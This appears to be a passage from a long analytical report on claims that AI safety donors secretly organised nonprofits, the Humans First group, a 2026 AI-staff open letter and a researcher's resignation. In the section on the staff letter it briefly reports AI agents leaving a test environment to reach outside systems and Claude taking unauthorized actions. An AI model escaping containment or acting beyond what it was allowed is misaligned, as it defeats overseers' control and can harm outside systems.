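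The nonprofits coordinated openly with one another. Encode and The Midas Project worked together on an open letter asking OpenAI to be transparent about its restructuring, and Encode joined Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology on another campaign. This doesn't show that a donor directed them. Meta, a competitor of OpenAI, also publicly opposed the restructuring. In December 2024 it wrote to California's attorney general that letting OpenAI convert would "set a dangerous precedent", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The letter is not evidence that Meta paid the nonprofits.

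### What happened in court

Encode objected in writing and refused to hand over its documents. Calvin said that OpenAI never replied, but Kwon described civil exchanges between the lawyers, in which Encode's lawyer said some of the documents did not exist and refused to provide others. Kwon wrote in October, "Discovery is now closed", meaning that the period for gathering evidence had ended. Johnston also did not produce everything OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena against Encode, but Calvin said it did not pursue the matter, so its suspicion about Encode's donors remained largely untested.

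The court had meanwhile become impatient with OpenAI's search for evidence about Musk's bid. Musk's lawyers called the search irrelevant to that stage of the case, while OpenAI's said their requests were targeted and would "span weeks, not years". In August, a judge who had allowed the search said the court was reconsidering after seeing "the scope of the discovery and potential discovery" OpenAI wanted. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge paused further inquiries about the bid, and about any part Meta had played in it, at the end of the month.

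Calvin and Mowshowitz cited the judge's criticism of OpenAI. The criticism suggests that OpenAI was asking for too much, but the order was about the bid and Meta, and did not decide whether a nonprofit had to reveal its donors.

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it had completed its restructuring, with its nonprofit still in control of the business, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Musk's case went to trial in spring 2026. The jury took less than two hours to find that he had waited too long to sue, according to a news story that Encode reprinted, and the verdict did not resolve who had funded OpenAI's critics.

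### Donor privacy and the case for disclosure

The main American precedent on keeping supporters' names private is NAACP v. Alabama (1958). Alabama had sued in 1956 to stop the NAACP, the country's leading Black civil rights organisation, from operating in the state. A state court ordered the organisation to hand over its Alabama members' names and addresses, and fined it $100,000 when it refused. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the NAACP, holding that the freedom to associate protected the list. Members whose names had come out in the past had lost jobs and faced threats of violence, so forced disclosure would probably drive members away and deter others from joining.

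Courts later extended the principle. In Perry v. Schwarzenegger (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California applied it to demands by private litigants. If a group shows that disclosure would probably deter its members from taking part, the other side must show that the information is highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere, and that the request is carefully limited. In Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's rule requiring charities to give the state the names of their major donors. California had collected names from every charity, although it seldom used them to investigate fraud.

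Mowshowitz cited both decisions in what he called an amateur legal analysis, written with help from OpenAI's GPT-5. He thought the demand for all of Encode's funders was far too broad but did not object to the request about gifts from Musk. OpenAI could have asked Musk for records of his donations, which makes it harder to argue that the information was unavailable elsewhere.

OpenAI nevertheless had a reasonable argument for seeking some information from the nonprofits. A company that secretly pays charities to attack a competitor differs greatly from a Black family in Alabama in 1956, and the public and the court would want to know about the payments. Musk's own records might also have been incomplete. Malay Mail reported that his side had explained a lack of documents about the bid by saying the bidders had mostly talked instead of writing. Page, despite his criticism, accepted that the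 counterclaims entitled OpenAI to evidence of harassment by Musk if its requests were narrow and well founded. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, was more sceptical and told The Verge it was "really hard" to see how the funding question was relevant.

The privacy argument is weaker for Encode's large donors than for the people who talked to Encode. A foundation already named on Encode's website has little to fear from OpenAI learning that it gave money, but a current or former OpenAI employee who had privately criticised the company to Encode could have much more to lose. The Midas Project had used confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees for *The OpenAI Files*, its report on the company, and would have had to hand those conversations to OpenAI to comply in full. OpenAI could have issued a narrower subpoena, asking each group only about money from, and contact with,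 Musk, Meta and people acting for them. That would have missed money that reached a group anonymously through a donor-advised fund, but a full list of donors might have missed it too.

OpenAI also seems to have kept asking questions after it got an answer. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said the foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. OpenAI may not have believed this, but the subpoena also asked for everything the foundation had on OpenAI's structure.

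Encode, which had three full-time employees, received free legal help with its subpoena, saving it thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance after the subpoenas, but every insurer refused him, at least one because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Grimmelmann said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

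Encode kept campaigning for state AI laws after OpenAI's demands, and the affair brought it more attention than ever, according to a 2026 podcast summary on the group's website. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, still had to decide how hard to fight a company she would be negotiating with for years.

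## Humans First and the charge of a fake conservative movement

OpenAI never showed that a rival was secretly paying its critics, but Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, had more evidence when he wrote about Humans First in spring 2026. The group had just launched as a "nonpartisan social movement", and one of its founders had been a correspondent on the podcast of Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Schachtel reported that two employees of the Center for AI Safety had incorporated the group. His article, *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, argued that effective altruists knew conservatives distrusted them and needed "a vehicle that didn't look like it came from them".

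Sacks shared a March article by Schachtel, "Built to Deceive", and repeated its charge that Humans First was a "censorship power play". There is little evidence of censorship. Schachtel cited no proposal by the group to control political speech, and one bill it campaigned for, Florida's AI Bill of Rights, would have required a parent's permission for a child to open a companion chatbot account.

Schachtel also has a stake in the dispute. He advises Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) that promotes Trump's AI agenda, has Sacks's endorsement and does not have to name its donors. The group said it would spend $100 million, but Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no election spending by the group almost three months after its launch. Transformer has the opposite stake because its main funder is Coefficient Giving. It also published the fullest account of how Humans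 First began, much of which supports Schachtel.

### Who started the group and who paid

That account, Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, begins with Joe Allen, the former podcast correspondent. Allen opposed AI mainly because he objected to transhumanism, the belief that technology can take people beyond the limits of the human condition. By May 2025 he was summing up his views as "Humans First". He never accepted that AI would ruin everyone, but he thought such warnings could be the basis for a social movement even if they were exaggerated. He says that he began discussions that summer about a new group with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety.

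In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California. The centre's staff asked Brendan Steinhauser to suggest a leader for its right-wing half. Steinhauser now runs an AI safety group called the Alliance for Secure AI, and was previously an organiser in the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. He suggested Amy Kremer, another Tea Party veteran, who had helped to organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led the left-wing half.

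NBC News reported that the centre had "incubated" Humans First and lent it money, which the group was to repay from later donations. By August Kremer had not repaid the loan and would not tell Transformer how large it was. The group did not answer a question about other funders.

Any link to Moskovitz is indirect. Open Philanthropy gave the centre more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, and some of that money could have ended up in the loan. Kremer said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that Humans First had taken nothing from Moskovitz and that he had not given to the centre for several years. Both claims may be true, but a charity can lend money it received years earlier.

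### What the group disclosed

At a town hall in a Manhattan church in March, a reporter for Spitfire News, an independent newsletter, asked where the funding came from. An organiser answered that the Center for AI Safety had incubated Humans First. The group was also open with the left-leaning audience about its conservatives. Allen attended, and Trump supporters appeared throughout the group's social media accounts. But Schachtel pointed out that its website left out the founders who came from the Center for AI Safety.

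A month after that town hall, Humans First relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives", with Kremer as chair. She told the Washington Examiner that left and right "operate in completely different ways". In Transformer's view, attacks from conservatives also played a significant part in the change. Allen, who wanted a nonpartisan movement, left over the split.

The new description was more misleading than the old one. Conservatives now ran the group, but grassroots conservatives had not created it. Its origin was easy to miss. In July, E&E News' *The right rises against data centers* called Humans First "the group [Kremer] founded".

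### What Bannon and Beck signed

Schachtel wrote that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck had signed the group's "founding document". They had in fact endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Future of Life Institute published under its own name in March 2026. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, lists 33 principles, including labels for bots and criminal liability for executives in some cases of serious harm. Trade unions and progressive groups also endorsed the declaration.

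An AI safety group did bring this coalition together. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, a Verge report reproduced by the Institute for Family Studies, describes church leaders and union representatives meeting in New Orleans at the invitation of AI experts. The guests still had to agree with the text to sign it, and, as The Philadelphia Inquirer noted, they did not necessarily share their hosts' most extreme fears.

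Later, in May, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a Humans First letter asking the president to require testing and government approval of the most powerful AI models before release. Bannon told Axios, in *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026), that the letter "takes us next level". Schachtel accepted that Bannon's and Beck's doubts about AI might be genuine. He wrote that the people behind the coalition "didn't build these views. They harvested them", which is a much smaller charge than the "fake grassroots movement" in his headline.

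### Whether it was astroturfing

Astroturfing means hiding a campaign's organisers and funders, and in the worst cases the supporters are missing or invented as well.

Humans First partly hid its organisers. It named its incubator to the first reporter who asked, which a group determined to hide its origins would not have done. But someone who found the group through its website would have had no easy way to learn that staff of an AI safety nonprofit had set it up and helped to choose its conservative leader.

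The charge of hidden money is stronger. The public knows who made the loan but not its size, or whether anyone else has paid for the staff, protests or travel. The loan could also give the centre some control, because a lender can press for repayment. If the centre eventually forgives the debt, it will have made a gift. Nobody has produced evidence that the centre used the loan to direct Kremer.

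*The New Republic* defended the founders, who had started a group to engage conservatives and then handed it over to them. Its article *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement* called this "coalition-building, not deceit". The handover does look like coalition-building, but the founders could have put their names on the website without weakening the coalition.

The people who turned out were real, though it is less clear that they were Humans First's own supporters. Schachtel said the group's early Instagram posts showed almost only staff of organisations close to effective altruism. But more than fifty people came to the Manhattan town hall, including a student worried about entry-level jobs and a therapist whose patients were taking their problems to chatbots. The group announced that protests against data centres would take place in 37 states on 18 July,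 with at least 18 rallies in Texas. Logan Dobson, of the consulting firm Targeted Victory, claimed, apparently wrongly, that protesters in one of the group's photographs were AI-generated.

Transformer's reporter found more than 30 people at the protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, in rain and wildfire smoke. They included Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties. Renee Spaziani, who helped organise it, was part of a local group that had already been protesting at council meetings. She learned who Kremer was that day, from a journalist. None of the protesters who spoke to the reporter seemed to know much about Humans First beyond its name. They wanted to stop data centres, but Humans First does not support a national moratorium, according to what appears to be a preview of its protest site, *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*.

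Kenilworth is one town, and the Texas rallies may have drawn far more conservatives. But the Kenilworth case shows that the number of rallies is poor evidence of how many conservatives belong to Humans First, because the group could supply a date and some publicity to people who were going to protest anyway.

Some of the other evidence against the group is weak. In *Fake MAGA?*, an article on the conservative site The Daily Wire, Berrien emphasised the group's use of Action Network, an organising platform for progressives. The group may well have kept the software from the months when half of it was progressive. Berrien also said that the group had retreated from an "America First" position to a nonpartisan one, but it had moved in the opposite direction.

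One member's reply complicates Schachtel's account of progressives in disguise. The member, who claimed to be both an effective altruist and a political conservative, said that Sacks had misrepresented the campaign and urged other effective altruists to fight back harder, but did not dispute who had founded the group. In 2025 the same person had discussed AI risk on Bannon's programme and then asked effective altruists, especially those on the right, which arguments had worked best. When a reader warned that talk of "a prayer" for AI developers might seem insincere from someone who wasn't religious, the member answered that even an atheist could pray when facing extinction. The member was plainly trying to persuade conservatives, but did so in public and claimed to be a conservative too.

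### Conservatives who were already worried

Humans First can't have created conservative opposition to the AI industry. That opposition won its biggest victory in July 2025, six months before the group existed, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill.

Several of the Republicans who fought the ban had reasons of their own. For *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, another Transformer article, Woolf interviewed Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator who had been a teacher and school counsellor for more than 20 years. Texas had just passed a law to protect children from some uses of AI, and the ban would have undone it. Paxton wrote an open letter against the ban, although she wanted Texas to keep regulation light. Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing the power to protect their citizens. Senator Josh Hawley opposed the ban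 early, and Bannon helped defeat a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years.

The vote exaggerates how many senators felt strongly, since the ban's supporters gave up once they saw they would lose. But the letters and the vote are public, so readers can check this evidence without trusting an outlet that Coefficient funds.

Conservative policy specialists also organised among themselves. In *Fighting for a Better Future*, Littlejohn describes a Signal group chat that included many of the roughly two dozen people then working on conservative AI policy. After the vote they stayed in touch, met in September and founded the Alliance for a Better Future with Tim Estes, an AI entrepreneur prominent in the campaign for children's online safety. They wanted Congress to leave state laws alone until it had passed strong protections of its own, and they wanted age limits on AI companions.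 Littlejohn, who works at the think tank American Compass, doesn't say who funds the alliance, so his account can't rule out money from AI safety donors, but it does show that the group and its aims existed before the organisation did.

Religious conservatives had other objections. Steinhauser told Woolf that many evangelicals believe God gave people a special place on Earth that nothing else should take. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies objected to what he saw as a transhumanist project to replace people and families. A group of ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025, however, wanted AI to speed up "responsibly".

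Conservatives shared the 2025 victory with AI safety groups, including Steinhauser's alliance and Americans for Responsible Innovation. But conservatives had their own complaints about children, jobs and states' rights, so donors worried about extinction did not need to invent them.

### What the AI safety movement may have added

The donors' side may have had more effect on what conservatives asked for. Bannon had spent more than a year warning mainly about jobs, but the May letter to Trump focused on bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. Its demand for government approval of new models is much closer to the AI safety movement's programme than to Paxton's. Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* reported that many of the signers were pastors. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reported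 that Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute also signed.

Kremer's own concerns seem to have widened in the same way. She said she joined because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping adults kill themselves. By July she was saying that AI "could wipe us off the face of the planet". She may have reached that view on her own, but people in AI safety openly hope for this kind of change. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which quotes McCoy, suggests that everyday worries "may be the gateway" to getting existential risk discussed.

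Under Kremer, Humans First turned to data centres, and in September it began a bus tour through states with close elections. Kremer sits on the Republican National Committee, and Talcott (2026), in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, expected the tour to cause trouble for Republican candidates. A fight over data centres would not obviously help Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, which needs data centres as much as its rivals do. In March the group had also asked politicians to refuse money from eleven AI companies, including Anthropic. A source familiar with the administration told Axios, in *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), that nobody in the group had any influence in the White House.

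The charge of astroturfing is therefore partly fair to Humans First, because its origins were obscured and its finances undisclosed, but its supporters were real. Those faults don't apply to the wider conservative movement, which had its own leaders and had already beaten the industry in the Senate. AI safety groups are still trying to win over more of that movement, sometimes openly. In July 2026, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

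## The staff letter and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, 2026

Humans First recruited people from outside the AI industry, but the most widely read warnings in the summer of 2026 came from inside it. Critics soon said that effective altruists had organised those too. The dispute is about a security incident involving OpenAI's models, a letter signed by more than a thousand employees of AI companies, and the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

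### From the incident to the resignation

On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that experimental AI agents had left a test environment and reached outside systems. Wang points out that Congress had two new bills on advanced AI by 23 July. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident as proof that the danger was "no longer theoretical". Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a revised version of the FRONTIER Act later the same day.

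The letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July. It had 1,134 signers that day, all from companies building advanced AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Five days later the programmer Simon Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, four of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies after it was published.

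Mowshowitz reprinted and endorsed the staff letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers wrote that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that the leading companies thought they "could be close to automating AI research". They wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Wang describes the letter as a call for the government to slow development, which is a stronger demand, because someone could want the tools to exist and think that nobody should use them yet.

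The companies gave people other reasons to worry that summer. The day after the letter came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own in July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company then suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks.

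Coxon, 27, resigned in a thread on X on 8 September. He had spent three years in all at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he said the two companies were preoccupied with beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He warned of "superhuman systems that can hack anything". Fortune (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times. The thread had 173 million views by 25 September, according to Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

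### Who organised the letter

The letter had "organizational support from two independent nonprofits", according to a statement Wang quotes. They were Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed a year earlier, and Guidelight AI Standards, led by Page Hedley and Steven Adler. Notebookcheck wrote that they "organized" the letter, which may be a bigger role. Organising could include writing the text and choosing the date, while support could mean running the website and checking that signers worked where they said they did.

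The organizers did a good deal of work before 28 July. About 86% of the names listed on 2 August were there on the first day, and getting senior scientists at competing companies to agree on a text takes time. The planning was joint, and the nonprofits did not hide their part in it. Almost every open letter with a thousand signatures takes the same kind of preparation.

Wang's charge of a "premeditated effort" is much broader, covering the letter, the security incident and Coxon's resignation. The case for including the letter depends mainly on the careers, donations and funders of the people behind it.

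| Link | Wang's evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Hedley and effective altruism | An account on the movement's forum since 2015 and a talk at its San Francisco conference in 2016 | A long association with the movement |
| Hedley and Longview Philanthropy | A post as director from 2024 to 2025 | Probably shared information with an adviser to major donors |
| Longview and Sam Bankman-Fried | $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund | Nothing about the letter, since FTX collapsed before Hedley joined Longview |
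| Hedley and Coefficient Giving | Hedley advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient | An indirect tie to a funder |
| Adler and Anthropic | Adler gave in April to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, which Anthropic funds indirectly | Similar political aims |
| Encode and AI safety donors | Encode's own published list of supporters | Shared funders |
| Lieu, Obernolte and Anthropic | Anthropic ranks second among Lieu's sources of campaign money and first among Obernolte's | Political support, and perhaps access |

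Wang may have missed the closest tie. The 2016 talk is listed under the name Michael Page, which suggests that Hedley is the former OpenAI employee who defended Encode and other nonprofits when OpenAI subpoenaed them. If so, the people behind Guidelight and Encode had been on the same side of a public dispute for about a year before the letter, and could have come to work together that way without a donor introducing them.

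Other links are weaker than they look. Wang counts Adler's time at the Roots of Progress Institute as a tie to effective altruism because its founder, Jason Crawford, is supposedly an effective altruist. But the institute exists to promote technological progress, which makes it an unlikely source of a plan to slow technology down. American law forbids companies to give directly to candidates for Congress, so the campaign donation rankings must reflect gifts from Anthropic's employees or from a political committee attached to the company. Showing that Anthropic wrote either bill would require more direct evidence than these rankings, such as a company draft with the same wording.

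The larger problem is that Wang would probably have found links like these even if nobody had planned anything. So much of the field's money comes from Coefficient that almost any two AI safety groups will share a funder, a former employer or an adviser. Suppose such links turn up for every letter that a donor secretly planned, and for nine in ten letters that AI safety groups organised by themselves. Finding them would then multiply the odds of a secret plan by about 1.1 (1/0.9), raising a 20% chance to about 22%. A draft of the letter with a funder's comments on it would be far better evidence, because it would hardly ever exist without a plan.

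The list of signers is hard to reconcile with central direction by donors. OpenAI endorsed a letter that Encode had helped with, although OpenAI executives had recently suspected Encode of hiding its backers. Meta's chief scientist signed even though Meta funds a super PAC that attacks the "doomers". Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn do not pay these signers' salaries. The signers may have put their names to a text that somebody else wrote for another purpose, but they are unusually well placed to judge whether AI research is close to being automated.

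Neither Guidelight nor Encode seems to have replied publicly to Wang. Their best defence against the charge of concealment is that the credit Wang quotes names them both.

### Coxon's earlier ties to effective altruism

Goertzel at first largely accepted the account he had read of Coxon's resignation, in which a programmer looked afresh at what he was building, became frightened and quit. Goertzel's son then looked into Coxon's past, and a week after the resignation Goertzel published a different account. He now described Coxon as a long-standing believer in AI catastrophe who had joined the laboratories, waited for the right moment and gone public with the help of his movement.

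Goertzel did not question Coxon's ability. Coxon had won a silver medal for Britain at the International Mathematical Olympiad, studied mathematics at Cambridge and worked as a biostatistician. He then spent three years at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text, and moved to Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Reports of his time there range from six weeks to four months.

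The evidence of Coxon's earlier ties begins in 2021, when he was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 he received $20,159 from a scholarship programme of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, according to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits. The records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public, and Goertzel called the exact figure "online gossip", though he was sure the programme had existed.

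If Coxon did receive the scholarship, he shared a funder with much of the AI safety movement four years before he resigned. That is very weak evidence about who knew of his plans in September 2026. Goertzel tries to link the funding to the resignation through 80,000 Hours, a careers service that Open Philanthropy funded and that has long encouraged people worried about AI to take jobs at the leading laboratories. But the service's advice reaches many people through a public website, and Coxon could have followed it without the service knowing who he was. Goertzel himself said that changing companies from within "isn't a stupid idea".

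He is more convincing when he says that the early ties change how we should read the resignation. A researcher who arrives without an opinion and leaves terrified has apparently learned something inside the company, whereas someone who arrived already worried may have learned less and might have resigned over evidence that would not have moved a colleague. Coxon's testimony is still worth something, since he spent three years close to the work and was not reassured, but it is less surprising than it would be if his fear had begun at the company.

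The same history also makes him look more sincere, because if he was worried enough to seek a scholarship in 2022, he held the belief before he had an audience for it.

Goertzel also argued that the timing was probably no coincidence, because Coxon resigned when the news would have the most effect. Coxon posted the day after Labor Day, when Americans return from the summer and Congress gets back to work, and a week after the report about Anthropic's pauses. A publicist might well have picked that date, but Coxon might also have spent the long weekend deciding whether to quit.

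### What Coxon gave up

Some people suspected, contrary to Goertzel, that Coxon was advertising Anthropic, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Coxon replied in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

This is a good answer to the charge of marketing, although Axios relied on Coxon's account and did not report the value of the shares. It does not answer Goertzel's charge. A person who wants to become a public advocate gains credibility by giving up a fortune, and Coxon told Time that he hoped to do work similar to that of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*. Even if he wanted that credibility, he would still have made a real sacrifice.

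Better evidence comes from people who kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about what staff believed. Fortune (2026) reported that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10% and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, also said publicly that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Both contradicted the reassurances companies usually give about their products. Their posts are good evidence that the fear is common among Anthropic's safety staff, but weaker evidence that it is well founded, because people who already feared AI may have been the most likely to seek those jobs.

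SiliconANGLE reported that Azeem Azhar, an investor who writes about AI, said an honest Anthropic would list the risk in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. A company can be sued over false statements in an S-1, so the wording there is better evidence of its official view than an employee's post.

### Who booked the interviews

The most serious accusation against Coxon came on 24 September from Pirate Wires, a technology publication whose founder, Mike Solana, has long worked for Peter Thiel's investment firm, Founders Fund. Coxon had said that he was not working with any outside organisation. But unnamed sources told Pirate Wires that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent people in AI safety, was booking his interviews, according to the publication's summary of its story, *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became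 a media superstar* (2026).

One source, whom Pirate Wires describes as having direct knowledge, claimed that DEY. had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to overlap with Coxon's announcement.

The significance of this depends on when DEY. became involved. Tens of millions of people had seen Coxon's thread by the morning after he posted it, and he must have had more requests from journalists than he could answer. If he phoned a publicist that day, he did what many people would in his position, and a firm that already worked on AI was an obvious choice. In that case the firm and its other clients had no part in the resignation, and there was little coordination beyond a shared publicist.

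The detail about Soares, if true, suggests that DEY. was involved earlier, because it could not have arranged interviews to coincide with the announcement unless somebody had told it the date. That would mean at least that information was shared, and arranging one client's appearances around another's news looks like joint planning. It still falls well short of central direction, which would require DEY. or one of its clients to have decided that Coxon should resign. The claim also comes from one unnamed person. Soares gives many interviews about the danger of AI, so some would have overlapped with any big story on the subject.

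Pirate Wires' summary gives neither the date nor the exact wording of Coxon's denial, which makes it harder to assess. He might have denied outside help on the first day and hired DEY. on the second, in which case the denial was true when he made it. He might also have thought that "third parties" meant advocacy groups and not a firm he had hired. But if DEY. was arranging his interviews when he said he worked with nobody, he misled the public about something readers would reasonably want to know. The summary contains no reply from Coxon or DEY.

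It also leaves out who paid. If Coxon hired DEY. with his savings, he was a private person buying professional help. If an AI safety group paid, a donor's money helped produce what looked like one man's unaided protest, and the claim of concealment would be much stronger. A dated invoice naming the payer would answer most of these questions.

None of this bears on whether Coxon believed what he wrote. A surgeon who resigns because her hospital reuses dirty instruments might hire a publicist when forty reporters phone her. The publicist may choose the best programme for her to appear on and talk her out of a rambling answer, but that doesn't change whether the instruments are dirty. We would think worse of the surgeon only if she denied having a publicist, because we would then wonder what else she had left out.

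Publicity help also explains less of Coxon's success than the story implies. According to *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026), Coxon posted on Tuesday and Axios interviewed him on Wednesday, the same day someone created a Wikipedia article about him. The first 100 million views came overnight, before most of the interviews, so the bookings can't have caused them. DEY. could have asked its other clients to repost the thread, but Pirate Wires does not mention this.

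Researchers had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety before, some of them better known than Coxon. The question in the headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?*, is hard to answer for anyone who credits the publicists. Their firm had many of the movement's leading figures as clients and presumably wanted those clients' earlier warnings to spread too. If it had known how to get 100 million views in a night, it would have done so long before.

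### Opportunism and premeditation

Wang is right that people who wanted regulation used these events. Lieu cited the incident within two days, and Sanders used the resignation to announce a bill. The Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, covered the incidents and the staff letter in *AISN #78*, an issue of its newsletter. Advocates who had worried for years about AI escaping control could be expected to speak up in the week it happened.

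The separate claim that the letter's organisers planned the crisis is hard to reconcile with the dates. OpenAI's agents caused the incident, and OpenAI and Hugging Face announced it. If the organisers began work only after hearing the news, they had seven days to write the text and collect more than a thousand names from rival companies, which would make the letter a hurried reaction. If they began earlier, which seems more likely, they were already planning a letter about the automation of AI research and were lucky with the timing.

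To connect the letter to Coxon's resignation, Wang would need to identify a person or organisation involved in both. Guidelight and Encode supported the letter, but no published evidence seems to tie them to the resignation. DEY. may have helped Coxon, but Pirate Wires does not mention the letter in its summary. The claim that DEY. knew the date beforehand therefore supports Wang's case more than anything in Hedley's career does, and better evidence about DEY. could strengthen that case considerably.

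Treating careers and common patrons as proof of planning would also implicate the critics in a conspiracy. Thiel co-founded the Stanford Review, which published Wang's article, and David Sacks edited the Review as a student. Pirate Wires' founder has worked for Thiel's firm for years. Yet there is no good reason to believe that Thiel's circle arranged both investigations. People who share opinions tend to hire one another and to object to the same things at the same time.

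There is also a simpler explanation for why the warnings came at around the same time, which is that employees were reacting to incidents they had seen from inside the companies, without a donor's prompting. Within a few weeks, two competing companies reported that their models had done things nobody had authorised. Both paused some of their own training, although this delayed them in a race they badly wanted to win. Altman was talking about a need to slow down, and by late September he, Amodei and Elon Musk, who agree about very little, had all endorsed finding some way to pace AI development, according to Johnston.

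Another open letter had appeared in July, a little before *Pacing the Frontier*. It defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and Willison noticed that Anthropic was not among its signatories. The letter's organisers also agreed on a text, collected names and chose a date, and those steps alone do not make their effort sinister.

### Who spread the attacks

On 25 September, Johnston published an analysis of who was behind the critics in the newsletter Model Republic. He asked whether their attacks were honest scepticism about a rich movement, which he thought it deserved, or a campaign with ties to the AI industry and the White House. Johnston has a side in the dispute because he founded The Midas Project, which OpenAI had also subpoenaed. His group has said little about its own donors.

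Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and find dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of argument. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linked AI safety to the "woke left". Others attacked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or said existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. Most of these arguments were old, but all nine became much more common after Coxon resigned. Johnston thinks an essay by Amodei, "We Must Pace the Frontier", also prompted some of them and probably explains the interest in METR.

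He concluded that accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives had produced or amplified much of this. He named the *All-In* podcast, the advocacy groups Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of the advocacy. He also named prolific critics with no known ties to the industry, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and a few on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who think that talk of danger is industry hype.

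The finding that industry-linked accounts amplified the attacks is probably right, because reposts are public and many of these accounts belong to organisations that openly oppose regulation. Johnston's stronger claim of "a concerted messaging campaign" has the same problem Wang had. Some of the groups share a funder, Andreessen Horowitz, and the links between the podcast, the White House and Innovation Council Action make it likely that they shared information. But the accounts would all have posted more after 8 September even if the people posting had never spoken to each other, because they had all just seen the same thread. Johnston also mentions tabloid articles that "look as if they may have been planted", but this is still only a suspicion.

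His method can't measure how much of the backlash came from the industry. He searched for the attacks and then studied dozens of accounts that made them, so he was bound to find prominent and persistent critics. Suppose industry-linked accounts wrote 4,000 of his 10,000 posts, while all X users together wrote 400,000 such posts. Those accounts would look dominant in his collection but would have written only 1% of the total. They could still have mattered a lot, because a White House repost reaches far more people than an ordinary user's post, but measuring their influence would require knowing how many people saw each post. Keyword searches also miss attacks in unusual words and pick up people who repeat a phrase to mock it.

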